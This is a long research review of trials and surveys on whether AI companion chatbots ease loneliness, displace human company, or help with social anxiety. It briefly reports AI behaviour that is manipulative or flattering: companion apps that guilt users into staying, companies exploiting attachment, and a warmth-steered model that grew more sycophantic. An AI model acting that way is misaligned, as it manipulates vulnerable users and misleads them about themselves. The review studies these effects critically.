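The longest of the four trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or harmful use.

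The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them, whichever group they were in. Headlines could easily turn this correlation into a claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely, which would seem credible because the study was a randomized trial.

But the researchers randomly assigned only how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Participants chose how long to talk. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, and she starts spending half an hour a night with the chatbot. By the end of the month, the breakup has made her lonelier than she was at the start and one of the heaviest users. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts for people who were already lonely but not for someone who became lonelier because of a breakup during the study.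 The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

The same problem can affect comparisons between randomized groups. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. But voice itself led people to talk longer, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Six minutes was therefore about average for someone speaking, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen. Adjusting for time compares voice and text users who may have differed from the start, which loses some of the benefit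 of random assignment. The revised abstract no longer includes the claim about voice.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better than not having one. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did time spent with people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

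### Why Jessie helped and Sam did not

Much of the conflict between the first two teams disappears once short-term relief is distinguished from lasting change. Jessie's users rated their loneliness within minutes of a chat, while Sam's took the UCLA scale after two weeks. Li accepts that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. She told 404 Media that candy also makes people happy, but that a lot of it over a long time could harm their health. De Freitas has come to a similar view of the benefit, though not of the danger. He describes the effect of his own chatbot as "acute rather than durable relief".

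Timing doesn't explain everything, though, because Li and colleagues also asked students every day how isolated they felt, and Sam made no difference to their answers either. One reason may be that students chatted with Sam too little to feel heard. They had to send only one message a day and sent eight to ten on average, whereas Jessie's users talked for 15 minutes at a stretch.

The journal is a less likely explanation. De Freitas and colleagues also compared their chatbot with journaling, and the chatbot relieved loneliness more, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas. But the comparison can matter a good deal in longer trials. In the six-week wellness chatbot study that De Freitas cites, students who used the chatbot became less lonely than students who got nothing. The chatbots showed no advantage over Li's journal writing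 or Guingrich and Graziano's games, which at least gave participants a routine.

The human partners differed even more than the chatbots did. In the Jessie trial, the human partner was a stranger who spent 15 minutes with the participant. In the Sam trial, it was another new student who wrote every day for two weeks, probably had many of the same worries, and might turn up in the same lecture. It is not surprising that the students did more good than the strangers.

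The students in each pair had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. De Freitas raises this as an objection, a fair one since even a short meeting can build some trust. Introducing the pairs only online would show how much the meeting mattered. But the meeting can't explain why Sam did no better than the journal, because neither of those groups had a human partner.

De Freitas is also unsure whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but Li told Hepburn that it did. Li's collaborators at the University of Pennsylvania built in a memory so that Sam could, for example, bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned days before. It is harder to know how well Sam used its memory, because it ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

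All four trials used models much less capable than newer ones, which might do better. But limited capability may not be why Sam did worse than the students. Jessie already gave relief in 2023 with a version of GPT-3, and Sam expressed more empathy than the students did.

### Whether people need to give care as well as get it

Li thinks that Sam failed because it gave care but never needed any. "You never have the chance to give something back", she said in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an article from the University of British Columbia, where she works. She says people feel less lonely when they matter to someone, and helping someone is one of the main ways they learn that they do. For example, a student whose human partner is homesick can say something kind and see that it helped.

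The conversations fit this explanation. Students expressed much less empathy toward Sam than other students did toward their human partners, even though Sam expressed more toward them. But this could have nothing to do with loneliness, because people may see no point in comforting software.

Fellow students also offered things that Sam could not. Li mentions shared experience. A new student who admits to being homesick may get more from a peer's "me too" than from a paragraph of skilled sympathy. Peers can also introduce each other to their friends or invite each other to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about a third of those in the human group exchanged contact details. Some students may have become less lonely simply because they had made a friend.

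There is also some evidence that people can benefit without giving much back. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week program by Kahlon and colleagues (2021) in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. The callers' job was to show empathy, so they presumably gave most of the care. If so, what Sam lacked may have been a person who chose to spend time on someone else. This is close to the objection that a chatbot risks nothing by being kind. But the callers were doing a job, so even this explanation fits only loosely.

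An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying both who the partner is and what the partner does. Some human partners would only listen and offer support, as Sam did, while others would also talk about their own troubles and accept help. If Li is right, students' loneliness should fall more with partners who need something from them than with partners who only listen. If both kinds of partner work equally well, giving care does not explain the difference between human partners and Sam. Pairing students at distant universities would keep the shared experience but remove most of the invitations. This would show how much of the benefit came from new friends nearby.

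Researchers could also give a chatbot troubles of its own, but the result would be harder to interpret because users may not feel needed by a chatbot they know has no needs. Users who forget this may start to look after it, and De Freitas warns that companies can exploit such concern to keep people from leaving. Even if a needy chatbot reduced loneliness, that would be a poor reason to build one.

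In their first experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a person. Loneliness fell by about 10 points among those who believed it, compared with 7 among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot. But only 32 people in the analysis had believed it, they were grouped by whether they were convinced rather than at random, and they started out lonelier. Keeping up the deception for two weeks might show more about whether people need a real human or only need to believe they are talking to one, though an ethics board might well refuse to allow it.

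### People with fewer chances to meet others

Most of the students in the trial with Sam were not very lonely to begin with, according to Petrova, so the trial mainly concerns mild loneliness during a common life change. They could still have become less lonely, since those with human partners did. New students are also surrounded by others who want friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

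The evidence on lonelier people is thin and mixed. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people who were lonelier beforehand got more relief, according to Sasin and Stanford Social Innovation Review. That is encouraging, but people with high loneliness scores have more room to improve, and unusually high scores tend to drop at the next measurement even without an intervention. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users, who tended to be lonelier and have more mental health problems, with 47 less vulnerable ones. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who tended to become more emotionally attached were lonelier at the end, but this too is a correlation. None of the four trials set out to recruit people with attachment anxiety, social anxiety, autism or borderline personality disorder.

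The students who texted a peer also had help that lonely people rarely get, because the researchers found each of them a partner and asked both to write every day. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, argues that humans make better companions than bots only if someone asks them to show up. A university could easily arrange this for its new students, and the trial suggests it should do so before paying for a chatbot.

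A widower who can't easily leave his house may have nobody arranging anything like this for him. His alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone, and in De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, 15 minutes of doing nothing made people lonelier. Relief from a chatbot could be worth having even if he needs it again every night, as long as it doesn't make him less likely to answer the phone when his daughter calls.

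## Whether AI company replaces human company

A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening could stop answering his daughter's calls for at least three reasons. After the chat, he may not want to talk to anyone else. He may still want company but prefer the chatbot's, because his daughter is often rushed and sometimes cross and the chatbot never is. Or he may give the chatbot the time, news and concern that he used to give her.

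### Three routes to substitution

Each reason is an example of a different route by which AI company could replace human company:

- *Satisfaction*: the AI meets the person's need for contact, so they stop seeking it from people.
- *Comparison*: next to the AI, other people's moods, delays and demands become harder to bear.
- *Redirected care*: the person gives the AI time, confidences and concern that people would otherwise have received.

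Of the three routes, comparison depends most on consistency, because a moody chatbot that took hours to reply would not make a user's friends and family look worse. The other two depend on it less, because people can also become absorbed in an unreliable companion.

All three routes would reduce the widower's phone calls, so counting them would not show which route he had taken, but the routes differ in what else should change. If the AI satisfies his need for contact, he should talk to his daughter less without feeling lonelier. If he is comparing people with the AI, he should still want company, but a late call that he once shrugged off should now annoy him. If he has redirected his care, his daughter may notice before he does, because he no longer asks about her job.

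An experiment could test directly whether a steady AI makes people harder to bear by comparison. Researchers would give some participants a steady AI and others one that was sometimes slow or seemed distracted, then pair everyone with the same mildly unreliable human. If steadiness has this effect, the first group should rate the human worse and give up on them sooner. None of the studies below did this or asked users' friends or families what had changed.

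There is already some evidence against the idea that chatbots replace human company by satisfying the need for contact. If they did, users should want less contact, but in the three-week Replika trial, chatbot users briefly reported a stronger desire to connect than people who played word games.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer AI makes people more attached to it. They wanted to set its warmth precisely, so they used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.

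To make the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Relationship-seeking replies might contain humor, simulated emotion, claims of human experiences or signs of personal interest in the user. They then trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

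Steering replaces *a*, the model's internal state partway through its calculations, with *a* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was coldest at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at 1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at a dose of 0.28.

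Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 took part. They were randomly assigned to one of the five versions, to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. They talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one session and answered more questions about a month later.

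Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but someone can check their phone more and more often while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a warm AI might have a similar effect.

In the first session, people found relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and the relationship-avoiding ones had gained about as much.

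Participants' desire for the AI's company did not fade. Each week, they rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that their conversations were over. These ratings were 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In the second trial, a single session with a warm AI had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

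Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5. The warmest version was less popular, perhaps because it seems strange for a machine to claim lived experience and display emotion. A developer who tuned a chatbot to please users would therefore tend to end up near the dose that also made them most attached.

Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which they consider a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of policy, the estimate was one more for every 11.

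These figures could seem more alarming than they are. The researchers sorted everyone into one of four groups by how their ratings changed, so someone could apparently count as a possible case of dependency without being very attached. Feeling sad that conversations have ended is not quite the same as wanting more of them. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose an AI they had talked to for a month, and 93% of them had enjoyed the study.

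The researchers therefore added a behavioral test, in which people could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent did, but the rate was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking versions than for relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

A month with a warm, relationship-seeking AI did not improve psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health, which covered loneliness and social connectedness. Warmth made no significant difference to either. The social score was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions, and the margin of error made more than a small harm or benefit unlikely. The warm AI made people want more AI companionship but did not measurably weaken their social lives over the month. However, people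 used it for only a few minutes a day, so it had little chance to displace human company.

Talking about personal matters may have slightly harmed people's emotional health. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among people who did so than among those who discussed policy.

The trial varied warmth and relationship-seeking but not consistency. Every version was available for the same sessions and kept much the same manner throughout. The steering vector made that manner unusually hard to change. When simulated users asked strongly steered models to change their style partway through a conversation, the models' warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether an AI with a steady manner creates more attachment than one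 whose manner varies.

The trial came closest to varying what carries over between conversations when it varied the AI's memory. Participants clearly noticed whether the AI remembered them, but memory mostly had no effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became.

Warmth may explain only part of the difference between versions. Higher doses also made the model more sycophantic on a standard test, so people who got a warmer AI probably got a more agreeable one too. They may have become attached partly because it told them they were right.

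### Whether people come to prefer the AI

The best experimental evidence for the comparison route comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial reported in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants said before and after the month whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics.

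The topics were assigned at random, and ChatGPT was equally available and even-tempered in every group. Using a steady AI only for impersonal matters did not shift people's preferences, so it seems that people had to experience it as a confidant for their preferences to change.

Shi and colleagues argue that AI's reliability strengthens this shift, because people are sometimes busy or distracted, and going back to them seems harder after a month with an AI that never is. That may be right, but the trial had no unreliable AI for comparison. Participants may also have found ChatGPT better at emotional support than they had expected, without finding their friends any worse. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by asking people to choose between humans and AI. To show that other people had become harder to bear, they would need to measure how participants felt about a friend's late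 reply or bad mood.

People's preferences can also change without their behavior changing. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much people socialized. A month may be too short for a new preference to change someone's habits. Or perhaps people can say in a survey that they would rather confide in ChatGPT and still call a friend when something goes wrong.

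### Whether loneliness comes first

Surveys can follow people for longer and include heavy AI users, but these people chose to use AI, so their loneliness may have come first. For example, a man who moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel lonelier and start talking to a chatbot at night.

A large survey of users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, shows how easily survey results can mislead. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated chat transcripts. People with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used the app mainly for companionship, and those who gave this reason had lower well-being.

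More intense use was associated with higher well-being overall, but not among people who mainly sought companionship. In the researchers' model, each step up in intensity went with a 0.30 rise in well-being for other users, but almost no change (0.30 minus 0.31) for companionship users. Intense companionship users were therefore much worse off than other intense users, but no worse off than people who sought companionship less intensely.

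Opening up to the chatbot was more clearly linked to unhappiness. Companionship users more willing to share personal information had lower well-being, while for other users the link was slightly positive. But conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more to disclose, so distress may have led users to open up, rather than opening up causing the distress.

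According to the paper's figures, people with small social networks had lower well-being in general, but the link between intense use and *higher* well-being was stronger for them than for people with large networks. Network size made no meaningful difference to the link between companionship use and low well-being. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI companionship is especially bad for isolated people, or that it makes up for their isolation. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the study, could give a different impression because it reports that intense use was correlated with poor well-being among people with small networks.

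A panel study can help show whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Dunn was also the senior author of the trial in which students texted a chatbot named Sam.

Loneliness seems to increase social chatbot use, since people who felt more isolated or less connected went on to use chatbots more for social purposes. There is also some evidence that this use increases loneliness. When people's social chatbot use rose, they felt more emotionally isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

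The second finding is weaker than the first because it depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. It came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Dunn's explanation is that people's sense of connection changes more slowly than their feelings of isolation. But if AI were replacing friends and family, we would expect people to eventually feel less connected to them. Perhaps a year was too short to show this, or perhaps people felt more isolated without having lost anyone.

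Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction set in advance. Something else, such as the man's move to a new city, could also raise chatbot use first and feelings of isolation a few months later. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the satisfaction route, because if a chatbot had met someone's need for contact, that person should not feel more isolated.

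### Time with people

Few surveys of substitution have measured whether people see less of each other. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the Character.AI team, did so. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensely at the second survey, or sharing more with them, spent less time with people in person. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being a year earlier.

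This is what we would expect if AI displaced human company, but the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Someone who had always seen few people would look the same as someone who had given up seeing friends. The link was also small, with a correlation-like coefficient of −0.17 for intensity of use, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. People who used the app intensely at the start did not have lower well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for their original well-being and their current use.

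Most of the 63% who dropped out had left the platform that the researchers used to contact people. The participants who came back had been less intense users and had lower well-being at the start, so they may not represent the rest. The researchers used a statistical correction, but it can't account for differences they didn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues describe a harm that none of these measures would detect. A phone call takes time from other activities, but it also gives the person on the other end some company. When someone spends that hour with a chatbot instead, a friend may lose a conversation and gain nothing. This is how redirected care affects the friend, and a user could cause it even if their own well-being didn't change.

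Some users do seem to give care to their companions. Earlier research on Replika, which the Character.AI team cites, found users who believed that their companion had emotional needs and felt some obligation to it. Some apps encourage such feelings by making users feel guilty when they try to leave. But care for a companion replaces care for people only if the user would otherwise have given it to another person.

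### Replika users before and after

Another way to deal with reverse causation is to compare people who start using a companion with similar people who don't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Reddit posts. It identified 3,451 active Replika users and compared the 1,984 who had suitable matches with three groups of other Reddit users: those who posted in forums about assistants such as ChatGPT, in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and in general forums unrelated to AI.

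The researchers matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress. They then measured how each group's language changed from the year before a Replika user's first post about the app to the year after. The changes in the comparison groups show what might have happened without Replika, so the researchers subtracted them from the change among Replika users. This removed the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, including differences the researchers couldn't see.

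Users wrote more about relationships after they began posting about Replika, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts that a classifier flagged as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more than in the comparison groups. The paper also reports relative differences in lonely language of 63% to 106%, but relative differences can be this large when the classifier flags few posts in any group.

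Matching makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a woman's marriage ends in March and she joins a Replika forum in April, her earlier posts would match those of someone whose marriage survived. The researchers also dated the start of Replika use by a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come long after they installed the app. Because the researchers collected each person's whole posting history, including posts in forums for AI companions, some of the rise may reflect what people talk about there.

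The measure closest to substitution was how much people replied to others on Reddit rather than starting their own posts. Replika users' tendency to reply fell relative to that of people who posted about ChatGPT or voice assistants, but didn't change significantly relative to that of people in general forums. This is weak evidence of withdrawal, even online, and the data don't cover whether anyone stopped seeing friends.

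The team also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. They valued the companions' predictability, and one said that his "responds instantly and never judges". Some used a companion to rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work, while others came to rely on it or withdrew from people. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, attributes the withdrawal to comparison with the AI, whose unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", so that over time people stop reaching out.

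These interviews come closer than any other study here to linking consistency with substitution, but they show only that users notice and value an AI's consistency. To show that this consistency made people seem more demanding, the researchers would have needed to know how users felt about their friends before they had an AI companion.

### Who gains and who withdraws

If some users become more sociable and others withdraw, the average effect could be close to zero. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into seven profiles based on their use, personality and social lives. Session length did not significantly predict loneliness once the researchers accounted for other factors. People were lonelier if they had smaller social networks, were more prone to negative emotions, or used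 chatbots in a compulsive or harmful way.

Two of the profiles had similarly high scores for problematic use but differed in loneliness and social contact. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, had long sessions, but they were less lonely than average, had adequate social ties, and said that the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. "Lonely moderate users", 14% of the sample, were very lonely, socialized little and preferred chatbots to humans. A third group, "socially challenged frequent users", made up 11% of the sample and had little support and little trust in either strangers or people they knew.

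These profiles are not distinct enough to be used to decide who should have a companion chatbot. Their silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.04. A score near 1 would mean that users closely resembled others in their own profile and differed from everyone else. At −0.04, the typical user fitted a neighboring profile about as well as their own.

The survey also took place only once, so it is unclear whether the fulfilled users gained confidence from their chatbots or were already confident people who enjoyed them. Liu and colleagues worry that some lonely users who now use chatbots lightly could lose trust in people over time and come to resemble the socially challenged group. Surveying the same people a year later would show whether any had moved between profiles, and in which direction.

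## Practice and avoidance in social anxiety

Whether a chatbot that never judges helps socially anxious people practice or helps them hide depends partly on what keeps their fear going.

### Why the fear lasts

Socially anxious people meet others every day, and the vast majority of these encounters are harmless, as *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes* (2018) points out. In 1995 the psychologists David Clark and Adrian Wells proposed an explanation of why the fear persists despite so much harmless experience.

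In their model, anxious people enter a conversation believing things like "I am boring" and then turn their attention on themselves. A woman whose face feels hot may picture herself as bright red when she is barely blushing. Because she is monitoring herself, she misses the friendly looks that would have shown her she was wrong.

Safety behaviors also keep the fear going. A student who is afraid of saying something stupid may silently rehearse every sentence before she speaks. When nobody laughs, she concludes that the rehearsing saved her. *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* (Warnock-Parkes, Wild and colleagues, 2020) adds that such behavior can put other people off. The student may look distracted, so others become less welcoming and her fear seems justified.

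Using a chatbot could become a safety behavior for a socially anxious user even if she still sees people. If ChatGPT writes her messages to a classmate and the classmate answers warmly, she can credit ChatGPT instead of herself.

### How exposure therapy works

In exposure therapy, people repeatedly face what they fear and find that they can stay in the situation and the disaster they expected doesn't happen. They may face it in real life, in their imagination or in virtual reality. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025), the therapist and client first rank the feared situations in a "fear hierarchy". A socially anxious person might put meeting two or three friends near the bottom and giving a public talk at the top.

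Psychologists still debate why exposure works. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (2025) describes an influential account by Michelle Craske and others, called inhibitory learning, in which the person learns a second, harmless association that competes with the old fear but does not erase it. If classmates once laughed at the student, she will still remember it, but she can also gain memories of speaking in class without anyone laughing. On this account, she should learn most when she firmly expects people to laugh and they don't. What she learns may also stay tied to the circumstances in which she learned it, so a calm month with a chatbot might mainly teach her that chatbots are safe.

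Therapists who follow Clark and Wells test patients' expectations with experiments. The patient predicts how people will react, drops her safety behaviors, and watches what they do. Later she may deliberately bring about what she fears. Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe a patient named Clare, who thought people would reject her if she was boring. Her therapist invited a colleague to their video call, and Clare purposely talked to the colleague about things like household chores.

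The therapist can play the stranger in these exercises if nobody else is free, but Warnock-Parkes and colleagues prefer a real stranger, partly because patients find a stranger's feedback more convincing. Feedback from a chatbot in that role is open to even more doubt.

Surprise may matter less than Craske's account suggests. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025) analyzed the treatment of 268 people with panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places that seem hard to escape. Patients tended to expect more fear than they felt, but the researchers concluded that symptoms could improve without this mismatch. However, the study compared expected fear with actual fear, whereas the student's main prediction is about what other people will do.

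### What one acceptance is worth

A worked example shows why it matters who accepts her. Suppose the student thinks there is only a 20% chance that people are generally kind. If they are kind, she thinks a stranger will accept her 90% of the time. If they are harsh, she puts it at 30%. She starts a conversation at a party, and the stranger is friendly. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the chance that people are kind is now:

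(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

A second friendly stranger would raise her estimate to 69%. But a chatbot that accepts everyone would have accepted her whether people were kind or harsh, so friendly chats with it leave her estimate at 20%, no matter how many she has.

| What happens | Chance if people are kind | Chance if people are harsh | Her belief that people are kind, starting from 20% |
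|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger accepts her | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| A stranger accepts her after she rehearses every line | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| A stranger rejects her | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| A chatbot accepts her | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The second row shows what a safety behavior does. She thinks even harsh people would usually accept her if she sticks to her script, so she learns very little from their acceptance. Having a chatbot write her messages would have much the same effect.

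Meeting people is also risky. One rejection would cut her belief to 3%, and she would need about two acceptances to get back to where she started. If people are kind, they will accept her nine times out of ten and she will gradually learn this, but only if she keeps trying after a bad evening. She also has to notice when people accept her, which is hard for someone who spends the conversation monitoring her own face.

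### What a chatbot can still teach

The example covers only the student's belief about how kind people are. She may also believe that she will have nothing to say, and a chatbot can help with that. She can try different ways to start a conversation, get used to her racing heart, and find that she can keep talking for ten minutes. This practice may also get her to a party she would otherwise have skipped, where she can meet the stranger whose acceptance counts.

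Some clinicians defend safety behaviors on similar grounds. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) review arguments that these behaviors don't necessarily interfere with exposure and can make it more tolerable, help people approach what they fear, and give them a sense of control. On this view, a chatbot could help socially anxious people as long as they eventually stop relying on it.

But if a chatbot praises everything, the student can't learn from its praise how well she handled the conversation, or how strangers would respond. Its praise is informative only if it can also respond less favorably when she does badly. An AI with consistent principles can do this without mocking or punishing her.

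In *Could GPT help with dating anxiety?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed giving anxious people unlimited practice dates with an AI that they could "rewind". This would be an efficient way to learn what to say, but it could also become a safety behavior, because someone who rewinds after every awkward remark never finds out that the other person would probably have forgotten it within a minute.

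### Practice with simulated people

The best evidence that simulated people can help comes from virtual reality. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial by Anderson and colleagues that randomly assigned people to virtual exposure, real-life exposure or a waitlist. Both kinds of exposure reduced social anxiety more than waiting did, and their effects did not differ significantly. Bouchard and colleagues got similar results when they added virtual or real-life exposure to cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The gains were still there six months later.

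These results suggest that real acceptance isn't the only thing that can reduce the fear, since facing a virtual audience helped even though it can't accept anybody. Perhaps the audience frightens people enough for them to learn that they can cope, or perhaps the therapy around it led them to try more in real life.

A third trial, by Kampmann and colleagues, fits the worked example better. Virtual and real-life exposure both improved symptoms and increased how long people could speak in a speech task, so the gains showed in behavior as well as in self-reports. But real-life exposure brought broader gains, including a larger fall in fear of negative evaluation, the belief we would expect to be hardest to change with a simulation.

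The trials varied whether the people in the exercise were real, but not how steady or kind the simulated people were. Virtual audiences are not always kind. Some that Warnock-Parkes and colleagues offer to patients include people who look distracted or check their watches.

The evidence for chatbots is much weaker. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on 176 South Korean students who were encouraged to chat with Luda Lee, also known as Iruda, at least three times a week for four weeks. This chatbot has the character of a 22-year-old student and is meant to be the user's friend. The students' average social anxiety score fell from 25.3 to 23.2, and their average loneliness score fell from 28.0 to 26.4.

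Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the scores might have fallen without it. The changes were also small, about 0.15 standard deviations each. Positive emotions fell along with negative ones, which is odd if the chatbot was helping. Students may have given lower ratings simply because they were seeing the same questionnaires again. They were also less anxious on average than a group of Korean patients, so the study provides little evidence about people with a disorder.

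Luda wasn't a very consistent friend either. She was always available and usually kind, but 54 comments mentioned her poor memory and 17 were complaints that what she said about herself kept changing. The study therefore can't show how a more consistent chatbot would have affected users.

Luda offers conversation but no plan for making it harder. Zhang, Tsang and Peng (2024) built *VChatter*, a system that follows the steps of exposure therapy. One AI character acts as a therapist, asks what the user fears, and plans a scene for the day. The user then acts out the scene with one or two other characters. An easy scene might be ordering food in a café, and a hard one might be playing Truth or Dare with two characters.

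Ten university students with high social anxiety scores used VChatter for six days, doing two easy, two medium and two hard scenes. Their average score on a social anxiety scale fell from 57.9 to 52.2, and they said they avoided social situations less. One student planned to use a tip from the AI therapist the next time he ate out, which is a hopeful sign. But the study had no control group and didn't check how the students behaved with people afterward.

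VChatter also shows how easily a practice tool can shield people from what they need to face. The researchers surveyed socially anxious students, who wanted gentle partners, and so designed the characters to use gentle words even when playing someone irritable. One user found the characters in the hard scenes too gentle to be realistic, though others liked this. Eight of the ten users preferred the virtual scenes to interacting with real people. One felt that a virtual person "wouldn't form a negative impression of me".

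The AI therapist's advice could also be questionable. It told one user to think of strangers as robots, which she found useful. This may well have calmed her, but imagining that nobody is there is a new safety behavior, and someone who uses it to get through a conversation will learn less from a stranger's kindness.

*Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Canadian dating simulator in which the AI rejects the user. David Lafortune and colleagues had 32 men who were distressed about being single chat with a simulated woman called Marie. The men made small talk with her, then shared something personal, and in the last 15 minutes she showed no romantic interest in them. They felt more accepted and attractive during the first two stages and less so when she rejected them, but nobody panicked. Over the next three months, they reported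 less loneliness and anxiety.

A human psychotherapist sat in the room and talked with the men between stages. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether Marie, the therapist or time helped them. The researchers have not yet tested whether the men got better at talking to women.

One small trial did measure how people behaved. Honda, Morimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Automated and Human-Led Social Skills Training in Healthy Adults*, assigned 45 people to four weekly sessions with a human trainer, four with an automated one, or no training. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in then scored everyone in role-plays. Facial expressions improved with the human trainer, but the automated training had no significant effect. With so few people, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and healthy adults may have had little room to improve.

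### AI as a coach

An AI can also help by writing a scene for the user to imagine, without taking part in it. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang and Hong, 2026) tested a tool that writes personalized scripts of feared situations. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety and five therapists tried it, and the results suggest that it can help people prepare. The study tested only feasibility, but unlike a kind chatbot, the people in an imagined scene can be as disapproving as the user fears.

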